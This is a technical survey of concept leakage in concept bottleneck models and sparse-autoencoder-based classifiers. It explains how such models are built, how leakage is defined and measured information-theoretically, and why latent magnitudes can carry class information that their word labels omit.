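# Concept leakage in classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features

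## How a classifier is built on sparse autoencoder features, and what it means for it to leak

Concept leakage means that a classifier built to decide by named concepts also uses information that the names don't convey. Researchers first described it in 2021, in image classifiers that score a list of concepts, such as whether a bird has a black wing, and then predict the class from those scores alone. More recently, some researchers have built such classifiers on sparse autoencoders, small networks that split the internal activity of a large pretrained network into thousands of separate units. Each unit is named with a word, so a decision can be read as a weighted sum of words. How well those words explain the decision depends a good deal on how the classifier is built.

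### The concept bottleneck model

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of a radiologist using a network that grades knee x-rays for arthritis. She may want to know whether the network classified the joint space as too narrow, or how the grade would change if she marked a bone spur as present. An ordinary network, trained end to end from pixels to grade, gives her no direct way to inspect or change these concepts. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) makes both possible by splitting the prediction into two steps. A function g maps the input x to a list of concept scores, and a second function f, the head, maps the scores to the class. The prediction is f(g(x)), so the input can affect it only through the scores.

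They tried the design on two datasets. One holds 36,369 knee x-rays, each with ten clinical ratings such as joint space narrowing and calcification, and the task is to predict a four-level severity grade. The other holds 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

Training a CBM takes data with both concept annotations and classes, and there are several ways to use them. In independent training, g learns to predict the annotated concepts from the input, while f learns to predict the class from the annotations themselves. The two meet only at test time, when f receives g's output in place of the truth. Sequential training fits g in the same way but then fits f to g's predictions. Joint training fits both at once, by minimizing

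L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j)

where L_Y measures the error on the class y, L_C the error on each concept c_j, and λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ falls to zero, an ordinary network remains. As λ grows without limit, joint training turns into sequential training.

The regimes also differ in the head's training input, and this difference causes many of the problems discussed later. With yes-or-no concepts, an independently trained head learns from zeros and ones, while sequential and joint heads learn from logits, the real-valued scores that g produces before they are converted to probabilities. On the birds, joint training gave a 19.9% error rate on species, compared with 24.3% for sequential training, 24.0% for independent training, and 17.5% for an ordinary network. All three bottlenecks got about 3% of the concepts wrong, so the joint model predicted species better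 with hardly any change in concept accuracy. Koh and colleagues attribute this to the joint model's freedom to modify the concepts to suit the task.

CBMs are attractive because people should be able to explain a decision by its concept scores. Setting a score by hand and watching the prediction change (an intervention) should support statements such as "without the narrow joint space, the model would not have predicted severe arthritis". According to Koh and colleagues, the validity of such statements depends on how well the predicted concepts match the true ones, which they estimated by concept accuracy on held-out data. Concept accuracy measures only whether a yes-or-no score falls on the correct side of a threshold.

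### The sparse autoencoder

Annotating concepts for a CBM takes a lot of work because somebody has to choose 112 attributes and label them on thousands of birds. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies candidate concepts without annotation by decomposing the activations of a frozen pretrained network, called the backbone.

The backbone's own neurons make poor concepts because a single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have neurons, and that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space (a particular combination of neurons) rather than to a single neuron. If so, using features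 as concepts requires finding those directions.

In the notation that De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, use for image classifiers, let a be the backbone's activation on some input, a list of n numbers. The encoder of the SAE turns it into a hidden layer h of m numbers:

h = ReLU(W_Eᵀ(a − b) + b_E)

Here W_E is a matrix of learned weights, b and b_E are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number by zero. Each unit of the hidden layer is a latent, and its value on an input is its activation. A linear decoder then rebuilds the original:

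â = W_Dᵀh + b = b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + h_m d_m

The vectors d₁ to d_m are the rows of W_D. They are the dictionary vectors, the directions that the latents add to the rebuilt activation. Training minimizes

‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁

averaged over many inputs. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all the latents' activations, and since every non-zero activation adds to it, training drives most of them to zero on any given input.

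The hidden layer is wider than the activation, sometimes much wider, because of superposition. If a network packs more features into its activation than it has neurons, a decomposition with one unit per feature needs more units than neurons. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into anywhere from 512 to 131,072 latents. Many different settings of a wide hidden layer can rebuild the same activation, so width alone doesn't give a definite answer. Sparsity makes the problem tractable because training favours a setting in which few latents fire.

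This objective has no term for words or classes, so a sparse latent need not match any concept that a person would recognize. The objective also does not require latents to be simply on or off. Rebuilding an activation may take a lot of one dictionary vector and a little of another, and the penalty shrinks these amounts without making them equal. The code therefore includes each latent's magnitude, or how strongly it fires, as well as whether it fires.

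### Discovering first and naming afterwards

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) combined the two ideas in *Discover-then-Name*, with a model called DN-CBM. It is built on CLIP, an image network and a text network that OpenAI trained together to map a picture and its caption to vectors pointing in similar directions.

They began by running CLIP's image network over CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned pictures, and training an SAE on the resulting vectors. They didn't use the captions or any class labels. For the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, each vector has 1,024 numbers and the chosen SAE has 8,192 latents, eight times as many. They picked this SAE from a range of candidates by checking how well CLIP, without further training, could classify ImageNet pictures from the rebuilt vectors.

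Rao and colleagues then named the latents. When a latent fires, the SAE adds that latent's dictionary vector to its reconstruction. This vector lies in the space where CLIP also places text, so they passed the 20,000 most frequent English words through CLIP's text network and labeled each latent with the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to (the smallest angle with) its dictionary vector. This procedure doesn't use the images on which the latent fires, and it gives every latent a label even when no word is close. In a user study, the labels fitted well for many latents and badly for others.

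With the SAE and its labels frozen, the only part left to train for a given task is the head. It scores class k as

s_k = Σ_j w_kj h_j

with no constant term, and its training minimizes the classification error plus a penalty λ₂ on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero. Rao and colleagues trained heads in this way for ImageNet, for the scene collection Places365 and for the small-image sets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, all on the same bottleneck, and came close to the accuracy of a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on the backbone's activations. They tried values of 0, 0.1 and 1 for λ₂ and kept whichever head did best on held-out data, so a sparse head was an option in these experiments and not a requirement.

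An explanation of a single decision lists the labels of the latents with the largest contributions w_kj h_j. For two pictures of junkyards, "corrosion" tops both lists, followed by "car" in one and "tractor" in the other, depending on which is in the picture. These lists are easy to read and mostly plausible, but the labels alone don't determine the sum of the contributions, because each contribution is a weight times a magnitude.

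It is also worth asking how much of a bottleneck this is. Koh and colleagues squeezed an image through ten scores, or 112. DN-CBM spreads 1,024 numbers over 8,192, by means of a network trained to lose as little as possible. Suppose a linear probe scores some class as v · a, for a vector of weights v. Applied to the rebuilt activation, the same probe gives

v · â = v · b + Σ_j (v · d_j) h_j

and apart from the constant v · b this is a head on the latents, with weights v · d_j. Some head can thus imitate any linear probe, up to a constant for each class and the SAE's reconstruction error, whatever words the latents bear. The penalty on the weights works against this particular solution, because it would typically spread weight over nearly every latent. A strong enough penalty may rule it out. The architecture by itself does not.

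The joined model also inverts the usual order of the original CBM, as Rao and colleagues describe it. In the original, experts first decide that "bone spur" is a concept, annotators mark it, and training then fits a unit to the annotations, so one can count how often the unit is wrong. In a bottleneck of labelled SAE latents (an SAE bottleneck, for short), a latent's behaviour is already fixed before it gets a label, and there are no annotations to check the label against.

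De Santis and colleagues write that a concept name is "only a hypothesis" about what the latent does, and often one that is hard to validate. They therefore advise against using the SAE's hidden layer directly as a bottleneck where interpretability is the main goal. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) extends Rao's earlier approach. It first selects the few latents that a task needs, then trains the head, and names the selected latents last, when there are few enough for a person to check. The head still receives real-valued activations, rescaled so that no latent dominates just because its values are larger.

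### The first findings of leakage

Leakage is information about the class that the concept scores carry beyond what their labels describe in the input. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found it in the original kind of CBM within a year of Koh and colleagues' paper. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, they reduced the bottleneck for knee x-rays to a single concept. One clinical rating gives limited information about the severity of arthritis, so performance should have dropped sharply. They compared the model with an oracle, a head that receives the true value of that one concept. For the tenth concept on their list, the oracle's root mean square error was 0.80 grades, and the jointly trained CBM's was 0.44. The joint model beat the oracle on all ten concepts, even though it had to predict each concept from the image. Restoring all ten concepts reduced its error only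 to 0.42, so the single score had already carried nearly all the useful information that ten could.

Margeloiu and colleagues blamed the joint objective. The network represents each concept as a real number, although the concept takes only a few values, and joint training uses the extra capacity to encode information about the target. They judged the sequential and independent models to be roughly level with the oracle, and suggested that independent training might be the only way to make a CBM work as intended. Their results leave some doubt about whether the sequential model matches the oracle, since its error was lower for nine of the ten concepts, though usually by only a few hundredths.

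Leakage can occur without joint training, so SAE bottlenecks are not safe from it just because the SAE isn't trained on the classes. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) built a sequential CBM to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the training and test data, so both concepts were false of every image. A head that learned only this could do no better than 50%, but theirs reached 69%.

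The concept score leaks because it reflects how far an input lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four", so images on the same side still get different scores. In this experiment, the "is a four" score largely followed the main axis along which the digit images vary (a correlation of −0.72), and position on that axis alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. Any real-valued score carries such extra information, although training did not aim to include it. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even random concepts with no meaning preserve much of the layout of the data.

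Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) give a smaller example in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*. Four clusters of points sit at heights of roughly −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is "above zero", and the classes alternate from bottom to top, so knowing whether a point is above zero doesn't help predict its class. But the concept's score increases with height, which separates all four clusters. A simple classifier reached 86% accuracy with the real-valued score and 50% with the score reduced to yes or no. In their repeat of the digit test, the same change lowered accuracy from 67% to 51%.

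Lockhart and colleagues conclude that leakage comes solely from graded scores and that thresholding the scores prevents it completely. Mahinpei and colleagues are less sure, because they found that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can also capture more about the data than expected. Lockhart and colleagues worked with very few concepts at a time, which helps reconcile the two positions. An SAE bottleneck has thousands of latents, so it is closer to the case that worried Mahinpei and colleagues.

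Leakage also gets worse when the concept list lacks something the task requires. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' tests, the class depends on whether at least two of three independent numbers are positive, but the CBM has concepts for only two of them. A network given the true values of those two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The jointly trained CBM reached 0.999 because its scores for the two concepts also carried information about the third number.

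*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a hypothetical animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the concepts themselves cannot tell the animals apart. But the model might score a cat 0.95 for fur and 0.90 for tail, and a dog 0.90 for fur and 0.95 for tail. A person reading either pair of scores would conclude only that the animal has fur and a tail, while the head can identify the animal by comparing the two numbers. Joint training encourages this because small changes to the scores barely reduce concept accuracy but greatly improve classification. As Havasi and colleagues point out, the person supervising the model can then no longer be sure whether a high score for fur means that fur is likely or stands for something else.

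Training the head does not change an SAE's latents in this way, because the SAE is trained first. The head can still use any differences between classes in the latents' values. For example, if a latent labelled "fur" fires at 2.1 on most cats and at 1.4 on most dogs, because the backbone represents the two coats differently, a linear head can put a weight on that latent and use the gap to help separate the classes, while the explanation shows "fur" for both. In this respect, an SAE bottleneck is a sequential CBM with a very large number of real-valued scores. It also lacks the annotations that Margeloiu and colleagues used to build their oracle, so repeating their experiment would require first deciding when a label counts as true of an image.

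Critics of leakage fear that a user who inspects the concept scores can no longer fully reconstruct the model's reasoning. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) summarizes this concern before arguing that some leakage is benign. For an SAE bottleneck, one can test this by asking whether a reader could predict the classifier's answer given only a list of the labels that are true of the image, without the image or the activations. In an example from Rao and colleagues, the latents "colorful", "spheres" and "fence" fire strongly on a picture and the classifier answers "ball pit". The reader would have to predict that answer from the list of true labels alone.

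## Defining and measuring the information that labels leave out

Knowing which labels are true of an image usually leaves some uncertainty about its class, and knowing the scores that the head receives may leave less. Information theory measures both uncertainties in bits, and most formal definitions of leakage are differences between such quantities.

### From uncertainty to leakage

The entropy of the class, H(Y), is the average uncertainty about the class Y before any evidence comes in. Two equally likely classes give one bit, and 1,000 equally likely classes give about ten. The conditional entropy H(Y | S) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows S. The mutual information between S and Y is the reduction:

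I(S; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

The mutual information between S and Y is zero when the two are independent, and it can't exceed H(Y), the entropy of Y. Lockhart and colleagues give an example with four clusters of points. If the clusters are equally large, the yes-or-no concept provides 0 bits of information about the class, while the graded score provides the full 1 bit.

Espinosa Zarlenga defines two forms of leakage by comparing a concept's score Ĉ_i with its true value C_i. Task leakage means that the score carries more information about the class than the truth does:

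I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)

Inter-concept leakage means that the score carries more information about another concept than the truth does:

I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)

Leakage includes only the information in a concept's score that the concept's label leaves out, because real concepts are often correlated. If bald men in a set of portraits tend to have beards, a good score for baldness should carry some information about beards.

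Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a conditional definition instead:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

Here C is the list of all yes-or-no concept values, and Ĉ is the list of soft scores, which are probabilities. The quantity is how much the soft scores reduce uncertainty for someone who already knows every yes-or-no value.

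The comparative and conditional definitions can disagree. For any one concept, the rules of mutual information give

I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y) = I(Y; Ĉ | C) − I(Y; C | Ĉ)

so the comparison yields what the score leaks minus what it loses. A score that detects its concept badly and encodes something else about the class can come out at zero.

The definitions also differ in whether they consider concepts one at a time or all together. Suppose the score for "fur" also encodes whether an animal has stripes, and "stripes" is on the concept list too. The score for "fur" then shows task leakage, but the conditional measure doesn't rise, because it already accounts for every concept on the list, including "stripes". Two scores may also reveal the class only through whether they agree, which the conditional measure detects but a comparison made one concept at a time misses.

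If the true concepts determine the class, H(Y | C) is zero, so the conditional measure is also zero, whatever the scores are. This happens with the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, because researchers usually give every bird of a species the same attributes, by majority vote, and the full list identifies the species. Ragkousis and Parbhoo therefore kept only 45 of the 112 attributes.

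### Scoring one concept at a time

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned the comparative definitions into two scores. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) of concept i is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(Ĉ_i; Y) − I(C_i; Y)] / H(Y))

Dividing by H(Y) puts it between 0 and 1. The inter-concept leakage score (ICL) does the same for each pair of concepts, although it compares two predicted scores with two true values:

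ICL_ij = max(0, I(Ĉ_i; Ĉ_j) / √(H(Ĉ_i)H(Ĉ_j)) − I(C_i; C_j) / √(H(C_i)H(C_j)))

A model's overall CTL is the average over concepts, and its overall ICL is the average over pairs of concepts. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports a mean CTL of 0.157 for its models on a set of animal photographs and 0.184 for a baseline. The excess information in a single score in these models is therefore, on average, between a seventh and a fifth of the uncertainty about the class.

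Mutual information cannot be calculated exactly from a finite sample of real-valued scores, so Parisini and colleagues estimate it with the Kraskov-Stögbauer-Grassberger method, which infers the density of the data around each point from the distances to its nearest neighbours. They count model A as leakier than model B only if both leakage scores are higher for A with high statistical confidence, or if one is higher and the other is statistically indistinguishable between the two models.

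The main check on the CTL and ICL scores is an intervention that feeds the true concepts to the CBM's own head and compares its accuracy with that of a head trained on the true concepts. The further the CBM's head falls short, the more it had relied on information that the true concepts lack. Two CBMs trained on pictures of rendered shapes had perfect concept and class accuracy, to three decimals. Given the true concepts, one had no shortfall and the other fell short by 67 percentage points. CTL and ICL distinguished the two models. Across eight dataset settings, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was statistically significant in every setting.

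The oracle impurity score, an older measure from *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023), did worse. Computing it involves training a small network for each pair of concepts to predict the true value of one from the score of the other. Its correlation with the shortfall ranged from −0.06 to 0.82, and the impurity score varied a good deal when Parisini and colleagues evaluated the same model repeatedly. It remains in use, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026).

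Parisini and colleagues also checked that CTL and ICL stay near zero for hard CBMs, whose heads receive only zeros and ones. They say such models cannot leak. But Mahinpei and colleagues had found that many binary concepts can together carry extra information, which a score computed for single concepts and pairs would not detect. A value near zero therefore confirms that the scores behave as intended on single concepts, but does not show whether a large set of binary concepts leaks as a whole.

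In the same experiments, leakage was higher in 14 of 15 comparisons when the concept list was incomplete, and in 7 of 9 when a linear head was too simple for the true rule. Logit scores leaked more than probabilities, even under strong concept supervision. An SAE bottleneck has unbounded real-valued scores and a linear head, and its labels were not chosen for the task, so there is reason to expect leakage. These results may not carry over, though, because the experiments used jointly trained CBMs, and an SAE's latents cannot adapt to the head.

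### Estimating what the whole list of scores adds

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) estimates I(Y; Ĉ | C), the information that the concept scores Ĉ add about the class Y when the true concepts C are already known. It uses two classifiers, one that predicts the class from the true concepts and another that predicts it from the true concepts and the scores together. A well-calibrated classifier's average log-loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class) approximates the uncertainty about the class that remains given the classifier's inputs. The leakage estimate is the first classifier's loss minus the second's.

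To test the estimate, they generated data in which they controlled the leakage. Each example has 500 or 2,500 random features, and the first b determine the 50 or 200 true concepts. The scores mix in the remaining features, and the class depends on both the concepts and this leaked information. Raising b leaves fewer features to leak, so the estimate should fall. They tried 30 values of b in each configuration, with 500 to 10,000 examples, and averaged five runs for each.

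The estimate fell in nearly every configuration, but how steadily it fell depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable. Random forests often gave negative estimates, although true mutual information can't be negative. This can happen because each loss overstates the uncertainty by an unknown amount, and the classifier with more inputs may overstate it more. Makonnen and colleagues also tested only the direction of the change and didn't compare the estimates with the true number of leaked bits, so the method is better suited to ranking models than to measuring how much one of them leaks.

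Ragkousis and Parbhoo use decision trees to find where the leakage occurs. They first train a tree on the true yes-or-no concepts, with a minimum number of examples per leaf. The examples in a leaf share the concept values along the path to it, and the tree has found no useful way to split them further. They then train a small tree within each leaf, using soft scores for the concepts on that path and yes-or-no values for the rest. Because the minimum leaf size stays the same, any new split should result from the soft scores. They estimate leakage as the drop in class entropy from that split.

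On handwritten sixes, eights and nines with concepts for length, thickness and width, the first tree had 15 leaves. Using soft scores from a separately trained concept predictor added splits to three of them. In one leaf, a split on the score for "large length" reduced the uncertainty by 0.23 bits and raised accuracy from 45% to 58%. With a jointly trained predictor, a split in the same leaf reduced the uncertainty by 0.97 bits, and accuracy reached 81%. In the bird data, splits on the true concepts left red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers in the same leaf. The soft tree separated them by whether the probability of a solid breast pattern was below 70%.

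The method produces an explanation that a person can inspect, but it detects only leakage that a tree can exploit with reasonably large leaves. It would miss a class difference spread thinly over hundreds of scores, because no single split would separate the classes much.

### The F1-gap test

Accuracy gives a rougher measure of leakage that avoids estimating entropy. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor using the true concepts. This formalizes Margeloiu and colleagues' oracle comparison. Accuracy above the oracle's demonstrates leakage, but a model can leak and still score below the oracle.

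Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, made the comparison more sensitive by withholding the useful concepts. They rank the k concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the class, weakest first. For each ℓ from 1 to k, they train one linear classifier on the true values of the first ℓ concepts and another on the predicted scores. They then subtract the F1 of the first from that of the second (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). The result, with F̄ as the average F1 of the classifiers trained on true values, is

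LEAK = [1/k · Σ_ℓ max(gap_ℓ, 0)] / (1 − F̄)

A few irrelevant concepts should predict the class badly, so if their scores predict it well, the scores must carry information from elsewhere. At small ℓ, that information may come from relevant concepts further down the ranking. At ℓ = k, every concept is included, so any remaining gap must come from information outside the concept list or from graded values, which a linear classifier can use more easily than true yes-or-no values.

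On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the models predicted gender from 39 other attributes. An ordinary CBM scored 0.41. VLG-CBM, which gets its annotations from a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text together) instead of from people, scored 0.92. Both models predicted gender very well, with F1 of 0.95 and 0.98. The gaps stayed above zero even when the models used all 39 concepts.

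On birds, the ordinary CBM scored 0.10 and VLG-CBM 0.02. These low values are weaker evidence against leakage than they seem, because the true bird attributes are so informative that a classifier using them is hard to beat, and the formula counts every negative gap as zero. As with CTL, a concept score can lose much of the information about its own concept, leak other information, and still pass the test.

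Debole and colleagues compared several bottlenecks built with vision-language models but excluded DN-CBM, the one built on an SAE. Their test requires every model to use the same predefined concept list, but an SAE's latents are named only after training.

### Splitting the leakage of an SAE bottleneck

The conditional definition still helps to organize the ways in which an SAE bottleneck can leak. Let C be the annotated truth of the labels, a list recording for each latent whether its label is true of the image. Let Z be the latents' activations, and B the firing pattern, with a 1 for each latent whose activation is above zero. Anyone who knows Z can work out B, so the chain rule for mutual information gives

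I(Y; Z | C) = I(Y; B | C) + I(Y; Z | B, C)

The left side is the total leakage. On the right, I(Y; B | C) is the information the firing pattern gives about the class beyond the labels, and I(Y; Z | B, C) is the information the magnitudes add. The equation follows from the definitions, so it holds regardless of how the SAE was trained or how good its labels are.

If every latent fired exactly when its label was true, B would equal C and the firing term would be zero. Any mismatch can make the term positive, including one caused by a label that misdescribes what its latent responds to. The term can be large even when latents fire rarely. *SPARLING* (2023) uses the chain rule to bound the entropy of a single sparse unit by the entropy of whether it fires plus an amount for its value when it does. If each of DN-CBM's 8,192 latents fired on 1% of images, whether one latent fires could carry up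 to 0.08 bits, and the whole firing pattern could carry up to about 660 bits. Ten bits are enough to identify one of 1,000 classes.

Weak activations count toward the firing term because B treats an activation of 0.01 the same as one of 10. They can help identify the class even if they never rank near the top of an explanation. Applying the chain rule again, one latent at a time, splits the firing term into a sum of the information each latent adds to that from the latents before it. If a thousand latents each add 0.01 bits, they add 10 bits in total.

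This allocation between firing pattern and magnitude depends on the threshold. The latent labelled "fur" in the earlier example fires at 2.1 on cats and 1.4 on dogs. With the threshold at zero, it fires on both, and the difference between them counts as magnitude. With the threshold at 1.7, it fires only on cats, and the same difference counts as firing pattern. Raising the threshold can also move information from firing pattern to magnitude. If a latent fires at 0.05 on one class and is silent on the other, the difference counts as firing pattern at a threshold of zero and as magnitude at 0.1. The total stays the same in each case. A finding that most leakage comes from magnitude therefore means little unless the threshold is also given.

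Comparing a head trained on Z with one trained on B, as binarization experiments do, comes close to measuring the magnitude term and needs no annotations, but it does not condition on C. A weak activation may indicate that the label is false of the image, which adds no information if the label's truth is already known. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) made a related comparison on CBMs with automatically generated concepts, none of them built on an SAE. When they rounded the models' concept scores to yes or no, accuracy dropped about as much as when they substituted the true values, so the models had relied on the part of the scores that rounding removes.

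The total also describes the information in the scores, and a given head may not use all of it. For example, a head that gives a latent zero weight can't use what that latent leaks. If C contains all 8,192 labels, knowing which are true might identify the class of nearly every image, and both terms would then be close to zero. But a user may see only five labels in an explanation. To measure what the explanation leaves out for that user, C should contain only those five labels, and the equation still holds.

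### Obstacles to measuring it

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have computed CTL, ICL, the conditional measure or the F1-gap score on the latents of a labelled SAE bottleneck. The first obstacle is the lack of annotations. Koh and colleagues' bird data contain about 1.3 million judgements of whether an attribute is present, whereas judging 8,192 labels on 50,000 images would take about 410 million.

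A vision-language model could make these judgements, but its errors would affect the result. Debole and colleagues tested three such models as annotators. The best reached 97% precision and 90% recall on birds, but none exceeded 32% precision on simple rendered shapes. When an annotator misses a concept that is present, the measure can count legitimate information as leakage. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of CTL as a training penalty, with similarity scores from pretrained networks as the true concepts. Its CTL therefore measures information beyond what those scores contain, and the scores may themselves contain leakage.

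Even with perfect annotations, the number of latents makes leakage hard to measure. ICL would need about 34 million pairwise comparisons, and the oracle impurity score about 67 million small networks. A latent that fires on one image in 10,000 gives five non-zero values in a sample of 50,000, too few to estimate how its magnitude varies with the class. CTL also replaces negative differences with zero, so random errors push its average upwards. Over thousands of latents that carry almost no information, this bias could be larger than the leakage.

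Treating all the latents jointly avoids the pairwise comparisons but requires estimates in thousands of dimensions, whereas Makonnen and colleagues never tested more than 200 concepts. Parisini and colleagues warn that the bias in estimates of entropy and mutual information depends on the number of dimensions. For models that represent each concept by a vector, they stopped subtracting the information in the true concept because the two estimates were no longer comparable.

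Several studies measure how much SAE latents reveal about a class or dataset, but they don't compare this with how much the latents' labels reveal when applied to the same inputs. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) trains a classifier on each latent of a language model's SAE for 61 yes-or-no tasks and records the lowest loss for each task. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) computes the mutual information between whether a latent fires and which of two datasets the input came from. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) measures what share of the inputs that activate a latent belong to its most common class, both counting every firing equally and weighting firings by magnitude. A latent labelled with the name of a class should do well on all of these measures without leaking anything.

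Artificial data would supply the missing ground truth. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates activations from 16,384 known features and checks how well each latent's firing matches its closest feature. If researchers added a classification task by giving each example a class, they could estimate the firing and magnitude terms against a known C.

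## How strongly a feature fires, and what binarizing removes

A latent's magnitude can carry information about the class because of the way the encoder computes it. Let e_j be the encoder weights that belong to latent j, and β_j its offset. Whenever the latent fires, its value is

h_j = e_j · (a − b) + β_j

When latent j fires, its value is a sum of the numbers in the backbone's activation a, weighted by e_j, plus a constant. If the latent fires on two images whose activations differ by a vector δ, its values differ by e_j · δ. The background, the lighting and the species can therefore each shift the value if they move the activation along e_j.

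The latent would respond to one feature alone only if e_j were perpendicular to the directions of all the other features. Under the superposition hypothesis, the backbone represents more features than it has neurons, so there is generally no such direction. A negative offset helps by keeping the latent at zero when unrelated features contribute only a little to its input. But when the concept is present and the latent is above zero, these small contributions also affect its value.

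### A latent labelled "striped"

Suppose a latent labelled "striped" fires at about 0.9 on zebras and 0.4 on tigers, and the two classes are equally common. A head with a weight of 10 and a bias of −6.5 scores zebras at 10 × 0.9 − 6.5 = 2.5 and tigers at 10 × 0.4 − 6.5 = −2.5. If the head answers "zebra" for positive scores, it gets every image right as long as the latent fires above 0.65 on every zebra and below 0.65 on every tiger. The label "striped" is true of both animals, so it can't explain any of these decisions.

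Binarization replaces each activation with 1 if it exceeds a threshold and with 0 otherwise. With a threshold of zero, the feature's value becomes 1 for both animals. The original head then gives every image a score of 3.5 and classifies it as a zebra, so accuracy falls to 50%. Retraining the head can't improve this, because the two classes differed only in how strongly the feature fired, and the head's only input is now the same for every image.

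The head of Rao and colleagues' model has no bias, but another latent can act as one. If a latent labelled "animal" fires at about 1 on every image, giving it a weight of −6.5 is equivalent to adding a bias of about −6.5. The explanation then lists "striped" and "animal" for both zebras and tigers.

### Degree, size and confidence

The gap between 0.9 and 0.4 may be reasonable. A zebra's stripes have more contrast than a tiger's, so a higher value could mean "more striped". It could also mean that the stripes fill more of the picture, or that the backbone detects them more reliably. *Concepts from Representations* (2026), which builds an SAE bottleneck for images, says that a latent's value should ideally reflect how significant the concept is in the image. If it does, binarization removes legitimate information.

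A latent's values alone can't show whether its magnitude depends on the background or only on the stripes. Suppose the latent's offset is −0.5, stripes of any kind add 0.9, and open grassland adds 0.5. A zebra on grassland gets 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.9, a tiger in a forest gets 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and a lion on grassland gets zero. The latent fires only when there are stripes, so it passes any yes-or-no check of its label, although its magnitude depends on the background. Suppose instead that grassland adds nothing, and that a zebra's bold stripes add 1.4 while a tiger's add 0.9. The values are again 0.9, 0.4 and zero, but they now depend only on the stripes.

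A photograph of a zebra in a forest would show whether the background or the stripes are responsible, because the latent would fire at 0.4 if it is the background and at 0.9 if it is the stripes. For a large set of images, researchers could ask people to rate how striped each animal looks, then check whether the magnitude still helps predict the class among images with the same rating. If it does, the magnitude carries information besides how striped the animal is. The same check works for size and confidence, given a separate measure of each.

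For language models, *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a related test that needs no human ratings. A language model reads a latent's label and writes one set of texts that should activate the latent strongly and another that should activate it weakly. The score is the difference between the two sets' average peak activations. A large difference shows that the label helps predict how strongly the latent activates, but it doesn't rule out other influences. It can also arise when the latent doesn't activate at all on the second set.

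An explanation that says only "striped" doesn't give a reader enough information, even if the feature's magnitude tracks the degree of stripedness perfectly. The head in the example uses "more striped than 0.65", and a reader would need to know both the value and the scale to follow it. Whether this counts as leakage depends on whether the label is yes-or-no or graded.

### Whether weak activations fit their labels

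Reading a latent's value as the degree of a concept also requires the latent to respond to the same concept at every strength. Most labels are weak evidence of this. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) criticizes the usual practice of writing labels from the examples that activate a latent most strongly and then scoring them on a small part of its activation range. The method in *Concepts from Representations* likewise derives each label from the images with the highest values, so it extrapolates when it treats lower values as lesser degrees of the same concept.

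Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, give an example where the extrapolation fails. They studied transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that predict a network component's output from its input, on the small language model SmolLM2-135M. They sorted one latent's activations by strength into ten equal groups. In the top seven groups, the latent seems to fire inside docstrings, the explanatory notes in Python code. In the lower groups, it fires in a wider range of contexts unrelated to code. Its automatic label describes special characters and symbols that mark comments or code blocks, which roughly fits the strong activations but doesn't fit many of the weak ones.

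This example is a single latent, although Quirke and colleagues write that many SAE latents are interpretable only when they fire strongly. The evidence for images is thinner. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows the ImageNet pictures at the 100th, 75th, 50th and 25th percentiles of activation for rarely firing latents from four layers of a CLIP model. Some latents in two of the layers showed a fairly clear concept, but many in the other two remained ambiguous, and the contrast with randomly initialized SAEs was not always sharp. The paper relies on visual inspection and gives no score for each activation level, so it doesn't show how quickly the pictures stop fitting the concept as activation falls.

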